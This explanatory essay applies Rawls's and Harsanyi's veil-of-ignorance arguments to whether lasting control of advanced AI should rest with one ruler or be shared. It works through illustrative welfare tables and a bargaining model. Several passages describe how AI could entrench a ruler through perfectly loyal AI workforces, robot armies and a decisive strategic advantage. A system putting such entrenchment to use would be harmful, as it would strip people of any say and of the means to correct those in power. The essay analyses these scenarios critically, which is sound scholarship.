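# Veil-of-ignorance arguments for how humanity's long-term future should be governed

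## The thought experiment and the choice it is asked to judge

A veil-of-ignorance argument judges a social arrangement by asking whether a person would choose it without knowing which place in it they would occupy. For instance, someone comparing a society that permits slavery with one that forbids it must choose without knowing whether they would be a slave owner, a slave or neither. Philosophers and economists have mostly applied these arguments to incomes, taxes and basic rights. A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used them to ask whether lasting control of advanced AI, and through it of humanity's future, should rest with one person or a very small group, or whether many people should keep a share of it.

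### What the veil hides

The philosopher John Rawls named the veil of ignorance and gave it its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined parties who must agree on the basic principles of their society without knowing anything that could tilt the agreement in their own favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know nothing of their personal characteristics, their social and historical circumstances or their idea of a good life. So they don't know whether they are rich or poor, male or female, devout or not, or which generation they belong to. They do keep general knowledge of economics, psychology, politics and the natural sciences, and they know that they all share certain fundamental interests. Rawls called this whole situation the original position. Other writers use "veil of ignorance" more broadly, requiring only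 that you do not know which person you will be.

Rawls thought that if nobody can press an advantage and everybody takes the relevant facts into account, the principles they agree on will be fair. The veil of ignorance is meant to prevent people from pressing an advantage by hiding their own circumstances from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this with John Locke's seventeenth-century social contract, which has no veil. Locke's parties start with equal political rights but know everything about themselves, including their sex and how much property they own. He assumed that women, and men without enough property, would rationally give up their equal say for the benefits of living under a government. The result is a constitutional monarchy in which only a small class of propertied men votes and holds office. The propertied men can get this result without cheating, because they are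 in a stronger bargaining position and the others know it. If the parties didn't know their own circumstances, the deal would look much worse to them, because each would be far more likely to end up outside the ruling class than in it.

### Where the device came from

Rawls had predecessors. In the eighteenth century David Hume and Adam Smith described moral judgement as the view of an impartial spectator. In 1945 the economist William Vickrey framed the judgement as a choice under risk, asking which of several economies a person would like to join, given an equal chance of taking each member's place. John Harsanyi, also an economist, reached the same idea independently in 1953. In 1955 he added that you do not know which tastes and attitudes you will have, and that you must judge each life by the tastes of the person who lives it.

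Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001) identifies the step on which these arguments depend. Impartiality ordinarily means disregarding facts that ought not to matter. Vickrey and Harsanyi replaced "disregarding" with "not knowing", which turned a moral question into one about choice under uncertainty, for which economists already had a theory.

Vickrey and Harsanyi also both assumed that the chooser has the same probability of being each person. Mongin notes that Vickrey gave no reason for this equal-chance assumption, while Harsanyi more or less equated it with complete ignorance. But knowing nothing about your odds is different from knowing that they are equal, and Rawls rejected the inference from one to the other. His parties cannot assign any probability to ending up in a particular position. He also replaced the lone chooser with a group that must reach an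 agreement.

The most recent of the main versions is the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Buchak keeps Harsanyi's set-up, including equal chances, but replaces his account of how a rational person handles risk. She defends equal chances on moral grounds, as a way to give every person's interests the same weight, so her defence does not depend on whether ignorance implies equal chances.

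### Why the veil needs a decision rule

None of this determines what the person behind the veil should choose. Harsanyi recognized this, and Buchak opens her paper with his remark that the usefulness of the original position "depends on its being combined with a satisfactory decision rule".

An example of hers makes the gap plain. Suppose a number, a utility, can measure how valuable a life is to the person who lives it. Under Policy X, 1% of people are very wealthy and fulfilled, with short and pleasant working days (utility 7). Another 29% do well (6), 50% have enough money but work long, boring hours (4), and 20% scrape by in unpleasant jobs (1). Policy Y gives everyone a 4. Behind the veil, with equal chances, the 20% of people who scrape by become a 20% chance of scraping by. The average under X is

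0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01.

A chooser who goes by the average narrowly prefers X. One who looks only at the worst place prefers Y, where the worst place scores 4 rather than 1. A third, who counts every place but gives extra weight to the worse ones, may prefer either, depending on how much extra weight they give. With the weights that Buchak uses for a typical risk-averse person, X scores about 3.1, less than Y. The veil and the facts about society are the same in all three cases.

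Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected utility, Rawls's follows maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is best), and Buchak's maximises risk-weighted expected utility.

### One ruler or shared control

Social contract theorists disagreed about whether people choosing their own government would accept a single ruler. Thomas Hobbes argued that rational people without a government would authorise one sovereign with absolute power, because only such a sovereign could keep the peace. John Locke concluded that they would reject absolutism and want a representative assembly. Both had in mind rulers who aged and died and who depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, but advanced AI may remove both limits.

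In this report, *one ruler* means an arrangement in which a single person or a very small group has lasting control of advanced AI and, through it, of the future. *Shared control* means an arrangement that divides lasting control among many people or groups by votes, rights, property or treaty.

One ruler could last if AI removed the usual threats to a dictatorship. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that even dictators now depend on a coalition of supporters who may abandon or overthrow them, but a dictator with an army and police force of loyal drones and robots would not. The regime could also keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and use it to replace its AI workforce, so loyalty need not fade with time. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, strikes and uprisings would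 lose their force once machines did the work and the fighting, and an AI-run government could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. If only one power remained in the world, no rival could overthrow it from outside.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe one route to such a position, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. Roughly, whoever first builds AI far more capable than any human gets so far ahead that they can ignore everyone else's wishes.

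The same technology could also make shared control last, though this gets less attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two nations that verifiably bind their automated militaries to a treaty, and AI "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement on both sides. They note that both parties might come to regret such a settlement and still have no way out. A world government's constitution could also last for an extremely long time, because there would be no competing states to test it.

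All of this is speculative, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons why power may stay spread out. AI may speed up AI research less than many expect, in which case no developer pulls far ahead. Regulators and voters may also defend their power. It is also possible that no arrangement lasts, in which case the choice is an ordinary political one that later generations can revisit. The argument requires only a real chance that the choice will arise and that it will be permanent.

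### Gambling with resources and gambling with welfare

To compare the two arrangements, the person behind the veil needs a way to describe an uncertain future. A *prospect* is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes, on a scale that is assumed to be comparable between people, so that 60 for you and 60 for a stranger are equally good lives. (Rawls doubted that anyone can compare lives this precisely, and he made do with the weaker claim that we can tell who is worst off.) The *expected utility* of a prospect is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability:

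EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

The 4.01 for Policy X was a sum of this kind.

A person is risk-averse when they prefer a certain amount of something to a gamble that offers the same amount on average. People can be risk-averse for two different reasons, and much of the disagreement about rule by one person comes from failing to distinguish them.

Money has *diminishing returns* when each extra dollar does a person less good than the one before. For example, a person's welfare might be ten times the square root of her income in thousands of dollars, so that $100,000 brings a welfare of 100, $25,000 brings 50, and nothing brings 0. If she can choose between $50,000 for certain and a coin flip between $100,000 and nothing, both options average $50,000, but the certain sum brings a welfare of about 71, while the flip averages 50. She should refuse the flip, as she should for any certain sum above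 $25,000. This is true even if she doesn't dislike risk as such. Compared with the certain $50,000, losing the flip would lower her welfare more than winning it would raise it.

The same seems true of power for most people. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of someone who can either have guaranteed power over one life, their own, or take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, but most people would much rather have the certainty.

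The same person might instead choose between a life at welfare 50 for certain and a coin flip between a life at 100 and a life at 0. Diminishing returns, where a second million buys less happiness than the first, no longer give her a reason to refuse the coin flip, because welfare measures what the resources do for her. By definition, a step from 0 to 50 is as large as a step from 50 to 100. If she still prefers the certain 50, she is averse to risk in welfare itself. Some philosophers find that attitude reasonable and others think it a mistake.

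The word "utility" tends to blur the two. In the standard theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, economists infer a person's utilities from her preferences among prospects. If she turns down a fair gamble over money, the theory gives her a utility function that flattens out as money increases. The flattening may come from diminishing returns, dislike of risk in welfare, or both, and her choices among gambles do not show which.

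Economists are still working on how to separate the two. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on the marginal utility of money and, independently, on their attitude to "pure risk". Dietrich (2025) likewise treats utility as a hybrid of welfare and the attitude to risk in welfare. He criticises Harsanyi's "utilitarian theorem", a separate argument for adding up utilities that starts from conditions on individual and social preferences and doesn't use the veil. He says the theorem rests on a questionable, unstated assumption that society is neutral about risk in welfare, whatever its members feel. The double meaning of "utility" also causes problems behind the veil. Two people there can both claim to maximise expected utility and still disagree about whether to bet the future on one ruler, because one has included her caution in the utilities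 and the other hasn't.

### The running example

One set of numbers will serve from here on. They describe welfare, not money, power or a share of the universe's resources.

| Arrangement | What happens | Probability | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Everyone keeps a say | 1 | 60 |
| One ruler | The ruler turns out good | 0.7 | 90 |
| One ruler | The ruler turns out bad | 0.3 | 10 |

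The numbers are illustrative, and the 70% chance of a good ruler is not a forecast. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize power would have other bad traits too, which suggests a lower figure, at least for a ruler who takes power by force. The example deliberately gives a single ruler a decent chance of being good, because people's choices about a gamble that was worse on every count would reveal nothing about their attitudes to risk.

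The 10 stands for tyranny. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The 90 stands for a ruler who uses enormous wealth for everyone's good and whose monopoly on power removes some dangers of rivalry, such as war between great powers or a race between AI developers who skimp on safety. One can doubt that any ruler could deliver this much. 80,000 Hours observes that even a benevolent ruler would bring fewer values and ways of life into the future and might never question their own moral blind spots. The 60 stands for a good life under shared control, with some bargaining, delay and waste. It is certain only to keep the arithmetic simple, since real shared control could also fail.

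The example leaves out the ruler's own welfare. With eight billion people and equal chances, the probability of being the ruler is one in eight billion. Even if the ruler's life scored a million on a scale where a very good life scores 90, it would raise the average by only about 0.0001 of a point. The omission also makes no difference to a chooser who looks only at the worst position, since the ruler is not in it.

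Within each row of the table everyone fares the same, so the only uncertainty is about what kind of ruler the world gets, and learning which subject you are would tell you nothing useful. The veil usually deals with uncertainty about whose life will be yours, and the two kinds of uncertainty may call for different treatment. Later sections discuss that difference and apply each decision rule to these numbers.

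### The imagined veil and the real one

Writers on AI use "veil of ignorance" in two senses. The veil described so far is hypothetical, meaning that people know who they are but imagine not knowing in order to judge fairly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anybody, but Rawls did not claim that it could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he saw the original position as a way for people to work out what their own convictions about justice already commit them to, and anyone who rejects those convictions can reject the result.

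Bostrom and colleagues appeal to real rather than imagined ignorance, since no one is sure yet when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. They argue that because most people get diminishing returns from wealth, and probably from power too, an insurance-like scheme to share some of the gains would be to most people's advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to the United States and China, each of which might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. A later section considers whether such deals could work.

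This real veil is much thinner than the hypothetical one. The people behind it know their names, their values and something about their odds; Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some locations are less likely than others to produce advanced AI. The head of a leading AI company who estimates a one-in-three chance of winning faces a different bargain from a head of state whose country has no AI industry. The real veil is also temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once someone has won, they no longer have any incentive to share.

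The two veils also protect different people. Elsewhere in their paper, Bostrom and colleagues mention a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still share the risk from it. She has no realistic chance of controlling advanced AI and nothing to offer those who do, so a self-interested bargain among the contenders could leave her out entirely. Someone choosing behind the hypothetical veil has to allow that they might be her.

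## Harsanyi's veil: maximise expected utility

In Harsanyi's version of the veil, the chooser in a world of eight billion people has a one in eight billion chance of being the girl in the Azerbaijani village, and the same chance of being the head of a leading AI company. The chooser then picks the arrangement with the highest expected utility. On the running example's numbers, that is rule by one person, at least if "utility" means welfare. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it does.

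### The impartial observer argument

Harsanyi called the person behind the veil an impartial observer. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) start his argument from the claim that one arrangement is morally at least as good as another if and only if a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.

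"Rational" here means that the observer's preferences among prospects obey the four axioms of expected utility theory. She can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity). Under the independence axiom, mixing the same extra risk into two prospects doesn't change which is better. For example, someone who prefers shared control to a gamble on one ruler should still prefer it if, either way, there is a 1% chance that an asteroid will make the choice irrelevant. Under the continuity axiom, a small enough chance of a bad outcome doesn't rule out a gamble on a better one. In the running example, a good ruler is better than shared control, which is better than a tyrant, so the gamble must be worth taking at some chance of a good ruler below 100%.

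"Sympathetic" also has a narrow meaning. When the observer imagines being Ann, she ranks prospects as Ann does, not by her own tastes. Mongin discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu may each have to eat pork or beef. An observer who likes both meats must still count pork as the worse meal when she imagines being the Muslim, and beef as the worse meal when she imagines being the Hindu. She also needs to know whether the Muslim suffers more from eating pork than the Hindu does from eating beef, and she can't work that out from sympathy in this sense.

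The axioms let her put numbers on these judgements. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain how with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a coconut can have utility 0 and a banana utility 1. Ann's utility for an apple is the chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise) that she would find exactly as good as the apple. Say it is 0.8, and say Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.6. If Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, the observer faces a coin flip between being Ann with an apple and being Bob with a strawberry. Because she is sympathetic, she can replace Ann's apple with a 0.8 chance of a banana, and Bob's strawberry with a 0.6 chance of one. If she also thinks that a banana is equally good for either of them, and a coconut equally bad, the whole arrangement is worth the same to her as one gamble with a banana probability of

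0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

That is the average of the two utilities. With n people, the value W of an arrangement is

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

So the observer ranks arrangements by average utility, and she gets there by swapping equivalent prospects and multiplying probabilities.

The average depends on the assumption that a banana is equally good for Ann and Bob. If the observer thought that moving from a coconut to a banana did only half as much for Bob as for Ann, Bob's strawberry would count for 0.3 and the average would fall to 0.55. Harsanyi argued that observers who knew the basic laws of psychology would agree on such comparisons, because those laws determine how much satisfaction a person with given tastes gets from given circumstances.

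Mongin replies that this shows only that observers would agree on how much satisfaction each life brings, not that they would prefer the same lives. He imagines a Londoner who would like to live in Paris with a Parisian's cultural tastes, and a Parisian who would like to live in London with a Londoner's taste for success. They may both understand the two lives perfectly, yet they rank them differently. He concludes that, without a reason for all observers to rank lives the same way, the argument yields many impartial observers, each averaging utilities on their own scale. This logical point is persuasive, and it matters for rule by one person. Some people would hate to lose their vote however well the ruler treated them, while others would hardly notice. Two observers could agree on how many people feel each way and still disagree about how much extra comfort makes up for losing the vote.

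The running example sets this disagreement aside by stipulating that everyone's welfare is comparable.

### One ruler wins on average

Suppose for now that the observer's utility for a life is simply its welfare. Shared control then scores 60, and one ruler scores

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 63 + 3 = 66.

The observer chooses one ruler. She values that gamble the same as a guaranteed life at 66, so she would turn down shared control even if it offered everyone 65.

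The break-even probability p is the chance of a good ruler at which the two arrangements tie:

90p + 10(1 − p) = 60, so p = 50/80 = 0.625.

A good ruler would add 30 points to everyone's welfare and a bad one would take away 50, so the gamble is at least as good as shared control only if the chance of a good ruler is 62.5% or higher. At 60%, the gamble has an expected welfare of 58, compared with 60 under shared control. If tyranny left people at 0 instead of 10, the break-even probability would rise to two-thirds.

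### Why equal chances?

Everyone fares the same within each row of the running example, so the equal-chance assumption doesn't affect the 66. It matters when a ruler has favourites. Suppose a bad ruler keeps a tenth of the population at 55 and everyone else at 5. The average is still 10, so with a 60% chance of a good ruler, an observer with an equal chance of being anyone still scores the gamble at 58 and picks shared control. But an observer who gave herself even odds of being a favourite would expect 30 under a bad ruler, score the gamble at 66 and pick one ruler.

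Harsanyi's early defence, which treated equal chances as much the same thing as complete ignorance, moves from impartiality to ignorance and then from ignorance to equal chances. Mongin thinks that neither step is logically compelling. The second relies on a principle associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to think one likelier than another. Even Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's uncertainty should take the form of probabilities, disagree about this principle, and many accept any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another.

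Mongin works out what remains of Harsanyi's argument if each observer has her own probabilities of being each person. She still adds up utilities, but she weights each person's utility by her probability of being that person, and these weights are typically unequal. The result is far from utilitarianism, which gives everyone equal weight.

The other defence, which Buchak adopts and also finds in Harsanyi, is the moral one that equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight. Mongin does not dispute equal treatment as a moral principle, but he objects that starting from it assumes too much of the conclusion. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive utilitarianism from impartiality alone, but a smaller one for someone choosing between one ruler and shared control, who probably already thinks that the girl in Azerbaijan should count as much as anyone else.

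### Why expected utility?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) defends expected utility by appealing to ordinary decisions. People routinely take small risks for large benefits, and he argues that a rule like maximin is irrational because it would forbid this. He then applies the same test to the original position. Since the original position is meant to show how rational people would choose without knowing their circumstances, he rejects any rule there that would be irrational in everyday life.

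Harsanyi (1978) went further and called the axioms inescapable for serious policy decisions. He argued that, besides the basic laws of probability, a person needs to accept only two principles. Under probabilistic equivalence, two lotteries that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities are equally good, whatever physical process produces the odds. Under the sure-thing principle, a lottery that always yields at least as good a prize as another is at least as good overall. Both principles sound hard to deny, but the second becomes much more demanding when the prizes can themselves be lotteries, because it then serves as the independence axiom.

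Critics have mostly attacked independence. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair lottery can be better than any of its results. Suppose two people would govern equally well and enjoy power equally. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin between them is no better than giving power to either one outright, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that being treated unfairly is part of what happens to the loser and should be included in the utilities. This preserves the axiom but makes the utilities harder to know in advance. Buchak's objection, that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, would still apply even if the utilities included everything that matters about each outcome.

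### The aggregation theorem, which needs no veil

The "utilitarian theorem" that Dietrich criticises, which economists usually call the aggregation theorem, is easy to confuse with the impartial observer argument, because Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains both and both end in a sum. It has three premises:

- What is good for each person, under uncertainty, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
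- What is good overall obeys them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this principle Ex-Ante Pareto ("ex ante" because it concerns people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves).

From these premises it follows that overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

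The fruit example shows where the sum comes from. A coin can be used in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two uses of the coin are equally good. If two coconuts have a value of 0, half the value of satisfying both people must equal half the value of satisfying Ann alone plus half the value of satisfying Bob alone. The value of satisfying both is therefore the sum of the values of satisfying each alone.

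The weights in the sum need not be equal, and Harsanyi's original version didn't guarantee that they were positive. Equal weights require a further principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. With that principle and a fixed population size, the theorem gives the same ranking of arrangements as the impartial observer, because the sum and the average then rank them the same way.

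The theorem has no veil, so objections to equal chances and doubts about whether anyone can imagine being someone else don't apply to it. In the running example, it is also simpler than the veil argument. Everyone has the same prospect under one ruler, so if that prospect is better for each person than shared control, Ex-Ante Pareto implies that it is better overall, without any need to add up people's utilities.

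Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. For example, someone who gives priority to the badly off might refuse a gamble because it has a 30% chance of leaving everybody at 10, even though each person would accept it for themselves.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

The best-known objection applies to both arguments. Sen raised it in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark later formalised it. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's arguments add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers that represent a person's choices among gambles. Sen and Weymark argue that Harsanyi never showed that the two are the same.

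Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap between welfare and utility with two outcomes. In one, two people each have 5 units of welfare. In the other, one person has 10 and the other has none. The outcomes are equally good if we add up welfare. But if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, total utility is about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so adding up utilities favours equality. A utility function that rises more slowly as welfare increases produces prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Harsanyi's axioms are compatible with both prioritarianism and simply adding up welfare.

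The objection changes the verdict on one ruler. If the observer's utility is the square root of welfare, then:

Shared control: √60 ≈ 7.75

One ruler: 0.7 × √90 + 0.3 × √10 ≈ 6.64 + 0.95 = 7.59

Shared control now wins, although the odds, welfare levels and decision rule are the same as before. The square root here applies to welfare, whereas in the earlier example it applied to income, so it represents caution about welfare rather than diminishing returns. This observer values the gamble on one ruler as highly as a guaranteed life at a welfare level of about 57.6, compared with 66 for the risk-neutral observer.

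### Replies to Sen and Weymark

One reply is that people ought to be neutral about risk in welfare. John Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected welfare is at least as great. If that is true, utility rises in a straight line with welfare, and the observer's score of 66 stands. But Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, since it implies that playing double or quits with your whole welfare is as good as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. Harsanyi's other premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This argument seems weak, because the single correct attitude could just as well be moderately cautious.

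Another reply is that welfare may have no scale of its own. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi along these lines. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain her view with boxes in a warehouse. You can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, volume or area of a face. Similarly, we can often tell which life is better, but there may be no settled fact about how much better. If so, we may choose to measure differences in welfare by people's choices among gambles, and then utility and welfare match by definition.

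This may well rescue Harsanyi's claim to be a utilitarian, but it doesn't rescue the case for one ruler. If choices among gambles define welfare, then rating shared control at 60, on a scale where tyranny is 10 and a good ruler is 90, just means that people would find it exactly as good as a 62.5% chance of the good ruler and tyranny otherwise. The cautious observer would reject that rating, because she is indifferent at about 72.5%. On her scale shared control is worth about 68, which still beats the 66 for one ruler. Her caution is now reflected in the welfare numbers instead of the curve of the utility function, but she makes the same choice.

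Welfare can also be measured in other ways. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in full health. If the answer is four, the poor state scores a quarter. This avoids gambles, but it assumes that welfare adds up over a life, so that a person's fiftieth year in a given state is worth as much as the first. Economists have also proposed counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which assumes that welfare is pleasure and that each noticeable step is worth the same to everybody. Sen's question also applies to either measure, because a person can be cautious about gambles over it.

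Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the aggregation theorem's relevance without defining welfare by choices among gambles. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it can be extended to gambles while still obeying the theorem's conditions. Any social observer who accepts those conditions must then evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. The cautious observer will deny the assumption, because if everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare, no ranking can order riskless outcomes by total welfare and also respect everyone's preferences among gambles.

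In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agrees that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified, but he doesn't think their proposal justifies Harsanyi's conclusion on normative grounds.

For the choice between one ruler and shared control, what matters is how the utility function curves. The break-even probability for any utility function u is

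p = (u(60) − u(10)) / (u(90) − u(10)),

and four simple functions give very different answers:

| Utility of a life with welfare w | Attitude to risk in welfare | Break-even probability of a good ruler |
|---|---|---|
| w² | Risk-seeking | 0.44 |
| w | Neutral | 0.625 |
| √w | Cautious | 0.72 |
| log w | More cautious | 0.82 |

All four observers maximise expected utility, and all of them could have equal chances of being anyone. At the running example's 70% chance of a good ruler, the risk-seeking and risk-neutral observers choose one ruler and the two cautious ones choose shared control. At 40%, all four would choose shared control, and at 85% all four would choose one ruler. Between those figures, expected utility theory can't determine the choice without both the odds of a good ruler and the curve of the utility function.

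## Sharing control when nobody knows who will win

The choice made by Harsanyi's observer depended on how cautious she was about welfare, and reasonable people disagree about how cautious to be. But the states and companies that might win control of advanced AI would be gambling with resources and power, which have diminishing returns for most people. So even a purely self-interested contender who doesn't mind risk in welfare may have good reason to share control, as long as nobody knows who will win.

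### A sure share or a small chance of everything

Bostrom and colleagues claim that most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives. They therefore recommend spreading power widely enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances, perhaps through a set of inalienable rights. This is much less than an equal say over the whole future, which the example doesn't support. People would refuse to gamble with power over their own life because it matters to them far more than power over a stranger's, but they might still gamble with whatever power is left once their own life is secure.

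Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about wealth. Suppose one state became so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call the willingness to give up such a small share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. They argue that in a very rich world, minimising the chance that those in control give nothing matters more than raising the average amount they give.

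Sharing control among many people with different values is one way to get that guarantee, because some of them will probably be generous. But Bostrom and colleagues note that a single extremely powerful actor who is at least slightly generous would also be enough. So the point about wealth supports shared control only as insurance against a ruler who gives nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20% of everything with a 20% chance of all of it. The guarantee is better only for a contender who gets diminishing returns from a larger share or is somewhat cautious. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they also give a reason to share that depends on neither. Rivals who sabotage each other or race carelessly may end up with much less to divide, so a smaller fraction of what cooperation produces could be worth more than the expected winnings from a contest.

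They apply the same reasoning within a country. Today, almost everyone in the United States might agree that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that power, those people will do more to secure it, and restrictions that would have passed easily may become impossible to pass.

### A model of the bargain

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a simple model of a deal between the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) In the model, each power now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will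 fall to 1. The two powers agree on each side's chance of winning.

The value of r units to either side is log₁₀ r, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. One unit has a value of 0, 10 units a value of 1, and 10,000 units a value of 4. At even odds, the gamble therefore has an expected value of

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is the value of 100 units for certain. If the two powers agree to split the resources equally, each gets 5,000, or fifty times as much.

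If one side's chance of winning is p, gambling on winning everything has an expected value of 4p for that side. An equal split has a value of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, so the side prefers the split when 4p is less than 3.7, or when its chance of winning is below about 92%. The same is true of the other side, so both prefer an equal split when each has a chance of between about 8% and 92%. The range is wide because, on a logarithmic scale, half of everything has about 92% of the value of everything.

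Forethought measures the gain from a deal by its surplus. This is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between dealing and racing. The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
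| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless one side is certain to win, some deal would leave both sides better off. But a side with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of the resources, while the other side would settle for about 0.01%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The gap between 100 and 5,000 depends on the model's inputs. Each row below changes one input and keeps the odds equal.

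| Assumption | What the gamble is worth for certain | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's model | 100 | 5,000 |
| Value rises with the square root of resources | 2,550 | 5,000 |
| Value is linear in resources | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Five equal contenders, logarithmic value | 6 | 2,000 |
| Winner gets 9,000, loser keeps 1,000, logarithmic value | 3,000 | 5,000 |

If value is linear, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, the case for sharing disappears, because each side gets the same on average whether it shares or races. If returns are increasing, so that twice the resources are more than twice as good, the contenders would prefer to race. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This person would rather have a 50% chance of all the matter in the universe than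 be sure of half of it, because the gamble has twice the expected value. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

The row with five contenders puts numbers on MacAskill and Moorhouse's 20% comparison. Adding rivals strengthens the case for sharing, because each contender becomes more likely to end up with 1 unit. The equal share also falls, from 5,000 to 2,000, but this matters much less on a logarithmic scale.

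The last row shows how much the result depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser keeps 1,000 units, an equal split is still better than racing, but only when each side's chance of winning is between about 27% and 73%. A credible promise that any winner would leave the loser a tenth of everything would therefore provide much of the benefit of a power-sharing treaty without dividing control, because it would raise the worth of the gamble from 100 to 3,000.

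Logarithmic value isn't an extreme assumption in economics. Economists measure caution about money with an index of relative risk aversion, on which 0 corresponds to linear value and 1 to logarithmic value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4, the gamble in Forethought's model would be worth only about 5 units. But these estimates come from decisions about ordinary amounts of money, and it is hard to know whether they apply to decisions about dividing up galaxies.

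### Who wants all of it?

Most personal goals need very few resources on this scale. Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps five or ten more as backups. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive also needs only a tiny part of the universe. But a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, may value the billionth galaxy as much as the first.

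Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes values on this cosmic scale as very unusual today, and more common among altruists than among other people. It gives two reasons to expect more people to hold them after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Long reflection aided by such AI might persuade people to adopt them. Great wealth might also satisfy everyone's ordinary wants and leave them to spend the rest on whatever they tire of most slowly, which could be entirely selfish. The essay's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people would.

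Even if only a tenth of people wanted control of the whole future, that could matter a lot if they included the people in charge. Someone who tries to gain permanent control of the future is probably more likely than average to want all of it. A state's negotiators also may not share the values of its citizens, most of whom would be very happy with far less than half the universe.

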